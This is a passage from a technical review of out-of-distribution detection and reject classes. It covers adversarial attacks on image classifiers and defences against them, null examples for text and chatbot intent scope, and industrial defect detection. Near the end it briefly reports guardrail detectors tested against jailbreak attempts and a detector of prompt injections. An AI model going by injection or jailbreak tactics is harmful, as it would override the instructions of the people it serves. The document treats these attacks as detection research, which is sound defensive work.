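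Grosse and colleagues also made JSMA attacks on substitute networks, for both the digit reader and a detector of malicious Android apps. The table shows how often the defended network made an accepted error:

| Where the attack was made | Digits | Android apps |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute without an outlier class | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| Substitute with an outlier class | 6.7% | 35.8% |
| The defended network itself | 16.2% | nearly always |

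The defence is the same in every row of a column, but the success rate for apps ranges from under 1% to nearly 100%. The outlier class only raised the average number of features changed in a direct attack on the app detector from 2.3 to 5.8. Transferred attacks were clearly the weaker test here, although Grosse and colleagues describe them as especially powerful because such attacks had beaten earlier defences that merely made direct attacks hard to compute.

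Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the digit defence using a stronger attack that searches for the smallest change that makes the network choose a particular class. When they made the attack images on an undefended network, the defended network detected 98.5% of them and classified about half of the rest correctly. When they ran the search against the defended network, the attack succeeded every time, and the average distance from the original image rose about 10%, from 2.05 to 2.26.

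Carlini and Wagner also fooled a defended network without using its parameters. They split the training data in half, trained a defended network on each half, and attacked one to fool the other. They succeeded 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than those needed for the same transfer between undefended networks. Their attacker had half the training data, far more than the 150 digits available to Hosseini and colleagues' attacker, and trained a copy that included the defence. Grosse and colleagues now acknowledge in their paper that their approach is vulnerable to such attacks, which take more computation.

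Other designs share this weakness. Carlini and Wagner defeated all ten detection methods they studied. One method looked for unusual patterns of variation in an image. It worked on MNIST only because the border pixels of real digits are almost always black, and attacks had changed them slightly. An attacker could avoid detection by leaving the border alone. On CIFAR-10 there was no such difference to detect. If Roos's networks partly relied on greyness to reject altered digits, an attacker could exploit that similarly.

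A failed adaptive attack is useful evidence that a defence works, but not proof, because the attack may be badly designed. Another of the ten methods, which measures how much a network's answers vary when parts of it are switched off at random, detected 60% of the images from Carlini and Wagner's first attempt to evade it. They traced the failure to the quantity their search was optimising, and defeated the method once they chose a better quantity.

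### Filling the space between classes

Attack images cover only the parts of input space that known attacks reach. Several researchers have instead tried to fill the whole space between classes with null examples, so that any path from one class to another would cross a wide rejection region.

McCoyd and Wagner (2018), in *Background Class Defense Against Adversarial Examples*, used a single large and varied class of background images. In tests on handwritten characters, this helped to detect simple attacks but not advanced ones. *Controlling Over-generalization and its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection* (2018) blended correctly classified images from different classes and added them to a varied set of real outliers. Blending images to get examples near the class boundaries takes less computation than running many kinds of attack on a large dataset. The paper reports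 that attack images alone, without real outliers, did not effectively stop the network from assigning unfamiliar inputs to known classes.

PadNet, which Armon Barton developed in a 2018 dissertation, puts a "none of the above" class between the real ones. Its null examples include noised copies of real images and averages of a real image and an attacked copy of that image. Barton, Jatho and Berzins continued the work in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2021). They write that no earlier defence had survived counter-testing, and hypothesise that turning the sparse space between classes into a barrier class would improve resistance to attacks in general.

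Kallis (2023), in *Detecting and Defending Against Different Families of Adversarial Example Attacks*, a master's thesis that Barton supervised, tested two new ways of making the barrier on CIFAR-10. The first, 3-Mix, averages a photograph with three copies of it, each altered by a different attack:

$$x_{\text{null}} = \alpha x + \frac{1-\alpha}{3}\,(x'_1 + x'_2 + x'_3)$$

where $\alpha$ is random and every result gets the label "none of the above". A second version varies the weights of the three copies. The other method, SaliencyMix, combines a real image and an attacked copy by replacing the part that matters most for recognising the object.

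These null examples still show the original object because Kallis limited the attacks to about 3% of the pixel range. A 3-Mix picture of a truck, for example, looks just like the original picture. The network can fit the null label only by detecting the faint traces of an attack, and its rejection region isn't meant to depend on what the image shows.

The thesis gives average attack success rates of 0.12 for 3-Mix, 0.31 for SaliencyMix and 0.77 for Mixup, which is a comparison network without a null class. The SaliencyMix figure leaves out JSMA, while the other two include it. The table puts all three on the same basis, using the better version of SaliencyMix and the 3-Mix version behind the thesis's headline figure:

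| Training | Nine attacks without JSMA | All ten attacks | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 0.75 | 0.77 | 92% |
| SaliencyMix | 0.31 | 0.37 | 88% |
| 3-Mix | 0.02 | 0.12 | 89% |

Kallis seems to have run the attacks on each defended network, so they were probably not transferred. But they were standard attacks from a software library, and nothing in the thesis suggests that Kallis adapted them to avoid the null class. They were also untargeted, which means that any change of label counts as a success. On a network with a null class, the nearest such change may be into that class, and a standard attack can stop there.

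Against 3-Mix, the nine attacks changed the network's answer on nearly every image, but the new answer was almost always "none of the above", so almost no images produced an accepted error. An adaptive attack would have kept searching for a wrong real class.

Other figures also suggest that some of the attacks were weak. AutoAttack combines several attacks, including versions of auto-PGD, so with the same settings it should succeed at least as often as auto-PGD. But it never succeeded against 3-Mix, while auto-PGD succeeded 8% of the time. The Mixup network classified 97% of images correctly under auto-PGD, but only 92% of clean images. Each result comes from just 100 images, but sampling error is unlikely to explain all of these discrepancies.

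JSMA, an attack 3-Mix had not trained on, succeeded more than 80% of the time on average across eight settings. Some of those settings let it change every pixel, so the comparison with smaller attacks is not like for like. Kallis suggests adding JSMA images to the training set. That might stop JSMA, but the experience of Grosse and colleagues gives little reason to expect it to stop new attacks.

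Disagreement between networks can also create a barrier. *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification* (Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) combines several networks, each of which receives a differently transformed copy of the image. The system rejects an image when the networks disagree, which creates "buffer zones" without any null examples. Mahmood and colleagues designed it for attackers who can query the system and have its training data but not its parameters, so it too was not designed for the strongest attacker, who has the parameters as well.

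### Attacks that start from unfamiliar images

All these attacks start with a real example of a known class. An attacker can also start inside the rejection region, with an OOD image such as a company logo shown to a traffic-sign reader, and alter the image until the classifier accepts it.

Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) tested two CIFAR-10 detectors this way in *Better the Devil you Know*. One was ODIN, which rescales a trained network's outputs and slightly adjusts each input, then applies a threshold to the network's confidence. The other was Lee and colleagues' classifier, trained with a uniform target on GAN images. Both reject low-confidence inputs, so an attack that raises confidence in a chosen class also evades the detector. The table shows the percentage of altered OOD images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of CIFAR-10 images. The attack could change each pixel by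 up to 8 or 16 steps out of 255.

| Starting images | 8 steps, ODIN | 8 steps, GAN-trained | 16 steps, ODIN | 16 steps, GAN-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet photographs | 81.6 | 42.5 | 98.7 | 45.4 |
| PASCAL VOC | 74.4 | 47.1 | 97.4 | 47.2 |
| ImageNet | 68.8 | 46.4 | 97.4 | 47.5 |
| Gaussian noise | 0 | 20.9 | 4.2 | 21.9 |
| MNIST digits | 72.6 | 4.6 | 99.8 | 5.2 |

The GAN-trained classifier did much better than ODIN on everything except noise, though it still accepted nearly half of the altered photographs. Its acceptance rates hardly change when the attacker can alter each pixel twice as much. That should make the attack easier, so the attacker's search may have got stuck, in which case a better search would find more images that the classifier accepts. The two detectors also used different network architectures, and ODIN's low acceptance rates on noise were specific to one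 architecture. Sehwag and colleagues found that noise was much more effective against another architecture.

Adversarial training on the known classes did not solve the problem. On a CIFAR-10 network trained this way, attacks reached their chosen class 22.9% of the time when they started from CIFAR-10 images and 87.9% of the time when they started from Gaussian noise. Training had made the network stable around real images but had not covered the neighbourhoods of OOD images. A network with provable robustness around real images had lower rates, 15.1% and 29.1%, but it classified only 66.2% of clean images correctly.

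Sehwag and colleagues then combined a reject class with adversarial training on OOD images. Their loss is

$$\alpha\,\tilde{L}(x_{\text{known}}, y) + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{L}(x_{\text{null}}, N+1)$$

where $\tilde{L}$ is the loss under adversarial training and $N+1$ is the reject class. They report that adding as little as 0.5% of an OOD dataset greatly improved robustness, and that some of the improvement carried over to OOD datasets they had not used. ACET and RATIO apply the same worst-case principle with a uniform target.

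### Detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

Florian Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that rejecting an altered image is nearly as hard as working out what it originally showed.

Suppose a detector labels a real image $x$ correctly, and either rejects or correctly labels every altered image within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. We can use this detector to build a classifier that never rejects and is correct for every change to $x$ up to $\epsilon/2$. Given an altered image $z$, the classifier searches all images within $\epsilon/2$ of $z$, finds one that the detector accepts, and returns its label.

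The search always succeeds because the original $x$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $z$ and the detector accepts it. The label is also always correct. Any image the search finds is within $\epsilon/2$ of $z$, and $z$ is within $\epsilon/2$ of $x$, so the image is within $\epsilon$ of $x$. The detector either rejects an image that close to $x$ or labels it correctly, and it accepted this one.

Conversely, we can use a classifier that is correct for all changes up to $\epsilon/2$ to build a detector for changes up to $\epsilon$. The detector accepts an image only if the classifier gives the same label to everything within $\epsilon/2$ of it. If an attacked image is within $\epsilon$ of the original, the midpoint between them is within $\epsilon/2$ of both. The classifier labels the midpoint correctly, so if the detector accepts the attacked image, that image's label must also be correct.

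Computing time limits these constructions. Each has to search every image in a neighbourhood, and with thousands of pixel values no known method can do this exactly for large networks. The theorem therefore leaves open whether a fast, robust detector could exist where no fast, robust classifier does.

We can check a claim about a detector by working out what it implies about a classifier. If AutoAttack failed against 3-Mix because no change of the permitted size could cause an accepted error, the same network would yield a slow classifier that is about 89% accurate under attacks of half that size. By comparison, the adversarially trained network that Sehwag and colleagues tested classified 87.2% of images correctly with no attack. It is more likely that AutoAttack missed errors than that a simple barrier class made the network this robust.

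The theorem covers attacks that start from real members of the known classes. It places no similar limit on keeping confidence low around OOD images, and researchers have been able to give guarantees for that case.

### Guaranteed low confidence

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) introduced GOOD in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*. The method computes an upper limit on the network's confidence over a whole neighbourhood of an OOD image and trains the network to lower that limit.

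The calculation starts with a range for each pixel, from $x_i - \epsilon$ to $x_i + \epsilon$. A unit that computes the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i x_i + b$ can then move from its original value by at most $\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for every logit, and from these a limit on how far any logit can exceed another. If that limit is 0.5 in a network with ten classes, then no class can score more than

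$$\frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5}+9} \approx 15.5\%$$

anywhere in the neighbourhood. This holds against every attack within $\epsilon$, including ones that nobody has invented yet. However, the ranges grow looser with each layer because the calculation ignores the fact that units cannot all take their extreme values at once. An ordinary deep network therefore gets a useless limit, and the network has to be trained to keep the ranges narrow.

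Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) describe this kind of training as difficult and harmful to accuracy. In *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free*, they separate classification from OOD detection. An ordinary classifier supplies the class probabilities $P(c \mid x)$, and a second, certified network estimates the probability $r(x)$ that the input is in-distribution. The system combines the two with the formula for the ideal scores under a uniform target. No class can then score more than $r + (1-r)/N$, whatever an attacker does to the ordinary classifier. If the second network guarantees that $r$ stays below 0.2 around an OOD image, every class score in a ten-class system stays below 28% there. The formula preserves the order of the classes as long as $r(x)$ is above zero, so accuracy is the same as the ordinary classifier's. A small change to the second network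 also prevents overconfidence far from the data.

The guarantee covers only small changes to images for which the second network already gives a low enough limit. It does not help with an unfamiliar image whose $r$ is high from the start, or with an attacked image of a known class, whose $r$ should be high. The same paper broke two earlier defences with better-adapted attacks, which is a good reason to want guarantees.

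*RODEO* uses adversarial training instead of a guarantee. It trains the detector on normal images and generated outliers, both altered by the small changes that most increase its error. This allows larger networks than a guarantee would, but the search for those changes may miss some, so the detector's robustness is established only against attacks that have been tried.

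## Does the approach work for text and industrial inspection?

Training on null examples has sharply reduced false alarms in text classifiers, including when language models write the examples. It works best on text plainly unrelated to the known classes. In industrial inspection, networks trained on artificial defects can find many real ones, but a network that does well on artificial defects may still miss many real ones.

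### What changes for text

A sentence is a sequence of words from a fixed vocabulary, and no word lies 10% of the way from "cat" to "dog". So we can't add a little noise to a sentence or average two sentences, as we can with images.

Random strings can serve as null examples for text, but they are very easy to reject. Only about one in a thousand random five-letter strings is an English word, so a classifier could reject nearly all of them by checking for familiar words, without learning anything about which texts fall outside its topics. Null examples therefore usually come from real writing on other subjects, blends of a network's internal features, or language models.

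### Wikipedia sentences as outliers

Hendrycks and colleagues applied Outlier Exposure to three small text classifiers as well as to images. One sorted messages from 20 online discussion groups (20 Newsgroups), one sorted questions into 50 types (TREC), and one judged whether movie reviews were positive or negative (SST). The null examples were single sentences from Wikipedia articles. After ordinary training, two more passes over the data with these sentences included were enough for the method to work.

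The tests used ten other sources of text, including emails, restaurant reviews and image captions. A false alarm here is a known text wrongly flagged when the threshold is set to catch 90% of outliers.

| Known classes | False alarms, ordinary | False alarms, Outlier Exposure | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, Outlier Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 42.4% | 4.9% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| TREC | 43.5% | 0.8% | 82.1% | 99.3% |
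| SST | 74.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 89.3% |

Hendrycks and colleagues found that detection improved significantly when they processed the outliers to look more like the known texts, though they published no figures for the improvement. Without this step, they warn, a network may learn to separate the two sources by easy cues, which makes it a weaker detector. For example, if the known texts were all in lower case, a single capital letter would be enough to identify an outlier.

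Processing does not remove every difference between sources, which matters for the movie-review classifier. One of its OOD test sets, IMDB, also consists of positive and negative movie reviews. Outlier Exposure raised the AUROC for flagging these reviews from 54.3% to 85.9%. That counts as a success on the benchmark, but someone sorting movie reviews would probably want the classifier to accept them. The rejection region seems to depend on the source of the text at least as much as on its content.

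Hendrycks and colleagues also tested language models as detectors. These models predict the next word or character, and they flag a text when its words or characters are too improbable. Training them to make uniform predictions on the outliers cut false alarms from 48.5% to 1.0% for the word-level model, but only from 99.0% to 89.4% for the character-level model.

### Requests outside a chatbot's scope

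A customer-service chatbot sorts each request by intent, such as checking a balance or reporting a lost card. It also needs to recognise out-of-scope requests, which it can't handle. Real examples of these are hard to collect. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (2019) describes a dataset with 150 intents for which crowd workers were asked to write out-of-scope requests, and only about 69% of what they wrote was actually out of scope. These requests make a good test because workers wrote them in the same way as the in-scope ones, so style is little help in telling the two apart.

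In *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training*, Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2021) trained a reject class on two kinds of null example. The first kind was unrelated sentences from reviews and a question-answering dataset. To make the second, they used the language network BERT to turn each request into 768 numbers, then blended the numbers of two requests with different intents in random proportions. This avoids the problem of averaging words, because the blended numbers don't have to correspond to any sentence.

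They hid some of the 150 intents during training and counted requests for them as out of scope in the test. The table gives F1 scores for out-of-scope requests, in percent. The last column shows the best score among the compared methods that train without null examples.

| Intents known | Unrelated sentences | Mixed features | Both | No null examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 36.9 | 87.8 | 92.4 | 83.0 |
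| 50% | 28.8 | 85.0 | 90.3 | 84.2 |
| 75% | 48.3 | 80.4 | 86.3 | 83.1 |

Training on unrelated sentences alone worked poorly, probably because an out-of-scope request looks much more like an in-scope request than like a sentence from a review. Adding them to the mixtures still improved the results. With 75% of the intents known, the mixtures beat the best method that uses no null examples only when unrelated sentences were included.

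Closely related intents remained difficult. On a dataset of 77 kinds of banking request, with 75% of them known, training with null examples gave an F1 of only 60.7 on the hidden kinds, compared with 56.9 for the best method without them.

Accuracy on the banking data stayed about the same over a wide range of mixture counts, then dropped significantly when each training batch contained 5,000 mixtures alongside 100 real requests. Zhan and colleagues suspect that some mixtures fall inside known intents. Another possible cause, based on the density-ratio formula, is that 50 null examples for every real one would push the ideal boundary inwards even if few of them overlapped with real requests.

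*DROID* (2025) still uses this approach, combining mixed features with unrelated sentences. Its results were most stable with about 500 of each per pass over the data.

*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) makes null examples by pairing real requests with wrong intents, so it doesn't need to write or blend any requests. It fine-tunes a language model on requests paired with descriptions of three candidate intents. Each request appears once with the three intents that a classifier suggests, labelled with its true intent, and once with three random wrong intents, labelled out of scope. Because the request is the same both times, the model can't infer the label from the wording alone and has to compare the request with the intents. However, random wrong intents may be too easy to rule out. In use, the classifier will offer the three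 intents closest to an out-of-scope request, and these should be harder.

### Null examples written by language models

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation*, Abbas, Azmat and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3 to write null examples for a classifier of toxic comments and a classifier of harmful chatbot answers. For far OOD text, Llama wrote a few sample questions, then used them as examples for writing more. For near OOD text, it worked from examples of the known classes. Abbas and colleagues filtered out repetitive and poor results, then trained a smaller language model with a reject class.

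For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier on real texts from the test source, keeping the training and test texts separate. The table gives FPR95, here the percentage of OOD texts wrongly accepted.

| Known task | OOD texts | No null examples, energy score | Written by Llama | Real, from the test source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | Maths problems | 96.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Toxic comments | Programming problems | 80.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
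| Toxic comments | Movie reviews | 70.4 | 10.2 | 0.1 |
| Toxic comments | Statements about minorities (ToxiGen) | 84.9 | 12.7 | 4.8 |
| Harmful answers | Maths problems | 47.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Harmful answers | Programming problems | 34.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Harmful answers | Sexual content, drugs and weapons | 92.5 | 55.8 | 22.0 |
| Harmful answers | Discrimination and hate speech | 92.9 | 66.4 | 50.6 |

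The generated examples matched real ones on maths and programming but were clearly worse on all four near OOD sets. Training on near OOD text could also reduce accuracy on the known task. When the null classes were sexual content, drugs and weapons, accuracy fell from 83.5% to 68.9% with generated examples and to 73.5% with real ones. A separate detector avoids this loss because it leaves the original classifier unchanged. On the toxic-comment task, it detected near OOD text about as well as the reject class did.

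These results depend on knowing what the OOD text will be. Abbas and colleagues wrote a different prompt for each test set, and for maths problems they instructed Llama to mark the final answer with the same symbols that the test set uses. This is closer to recreating the test source than to preparing for an unknown one. In a test on one unseen source, a detector trained on generated maths problems and statements about minorities rejected every programming problem at the same threshold. But programming problems are easy to distinguish from comments, so this is weak evidence of how the detector would handle unseen text closer to the known classes.

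It is also unclear whether a toxicity classifier should reject the statements in ToxiGen, since some are toxic, others are harmless, and the classifier could reasonably be expected to label both. Abbas and colleagues examined 145 statements that their classifier failed to reject, all of which the benchmark counts as errors, and found that it had correctly labelled 111 of them (77%) as toxic or harmless.

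Detectors can score much higher on generated text than on other text. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, had GPT-4o write instructions for specialised chatbots, along with on-topic and off-topic user requests. On held-out text from GPT-4o, two detectors had F1 scores of 0.99 and 0.97. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmless requests and attempts to get harmful answers, their scores fell to 0.72 and 0.83, reversing their order. Part of the drop may come from the test, because Chua and colleagues paired each request with the instructions of a randomly chosen chatbot, so many of the harmless requests were probably off-topic too.

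*Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026), a more recent study from JPMorgan Chase, tested a text version of a GAN on real customer queries. One language model writes off-topic queries, a second picks which of two queries is synthetic and generates an explanation, and a third uses the explanations to improve the first model's instructions. The researchers trained a small model on 250 real on-topic queries and 250 generated off-topic ones, then tested it on 200 real queries that people had labelled.

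The small model's accuracy was 76%, slightly below the 77% it would have reached by accepting every query, because only 46 of the 200 were off-topic. Macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, is a fairer measure. It was 0.66 for the trained small model, 0.45 for one trained on queries written without the feedback loop, and 0.44 for the small model without this training. The feedback clearly helped, but the detector was still weak.

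The same method worked much better on prompt injections, which are attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. It reached a macro F1 of 0.92 on real queries. Injections may be easier to imitate because they tend to use recognisable tactics, whereas an off-topic query can be about almost anything.

A detector trained on the *Fence* data can also reduce its training loss by recognising machine-written text, because all the off-topic queries are synthetic and all the on-topic ones are real. Lakara and colleagues saw the reverse confusion. When they let the guessing model's instructions evolve, the model drifted towards separating safe text from harmful text instead of real text from synthetic text, so they had to keep the instructions fixed.

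Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) object in *Trust The Typical* that synthetic outliers require someone to anticipate the threats. Their detector trains only on about 40,000 safe texts and flags a new text if it is unusual compared with them. When it caught 95% of the offensive texts in one collection, it wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe texts, compared with 75.2% for the best existing method they tested. But the safe texts were mostly instructions to chatbots, while the offensive ones were tweets. The detector could have scored well partly by distinguishing instructions from tweets, so training without null examples doesn't remove the problem of easy cues.

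### Pasted defects

In industrial inspection, the anomaly is often a small area of an otherwise normal image. A scratch covering 50 × 50 pixels of a 1,000 × 1,000 photograph changes only 0.25% of it. Noise images and unrelated photographs differ from a photograph of a defect-free part across the whole image, so a network can learn to reject them without learning to detect small faults.

CutPaste, which Li, Sohn and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes local null examples from photographs of good parts. It cuts out a rectangle, sometimes rotates it or changes its colours, and pastes it elsewhere in the same image. Another version pastes long, thin strips that look more like scratches. A network learns to tell the altered images from the originals. The final detector discards the network's classification layer and measures how far a new image's features lie from those of good parts.

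CutPaste's pasted rectangles have sharp edges, which are another easy cue. Natural Synthetic Anomalies, a 2022 method by Schlüter and colleagues, takes patches from other normal images and blends them in smoothly. Without extra training images, CutPaste reached an average AUROC of about 95% and the blended patches about 97% on MVTec AD, a collection of images of 15 kinds of object and texture with real defects. The methods differ in other ways too, so smoother edges may not explain the whole gain.

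Training on artificial defects can prepare a network for real ones, but testing on artificial defects is much less informative than testing on real ones. A network that detected only the edges of pasted patches would score perfectly on held-out images with pasted patches but miss a stain or a missing screw. Null examples that are not modelled on defects can even do harm, as VOS samples did in Karzanov and Detyniecki's tests on industrial parts. A manufacturer still needs some real defects to test whether a detector works.

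### A rejection class in commercial software

HALCON, a machine-vision program from the company MVTec, can generate its own null examples. As MVTec (2017) explains, the user adds one class to a small neural network, and HALCON fills that class with artificial points in feature space. It offers three ways to place them:

- outside a single box that encloses all the training data
- outside separate boxes, one around each class
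- only in a ring around each class's box

One setting controls how close the points come to the boxes, and another controls how many points there are. Training time grows in proportion to the total number of real and artificial samples.

The choice of boxes affects how much empty space is left without null examples. Suppose there are two features, and two classes fill 1 × 1 squares at opposite corners of a 10 × 10 area. A single box around both leaves 98% of that area with neither real data nor null examples, so the network may assign all of it to the two classes. A separate box for each class avoids this gap but can still be mostly empty. With ten features, a ball-shaped class fills only 0.25% of the smallest box around it, and HALCON places no null examples in the rest.

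MVTec's guide gives no figures for how many unfamiliar parts the rejection class catches, how many good parts it rejects, or how well each of the three placements works. Users have to measure these rates on their own parts.
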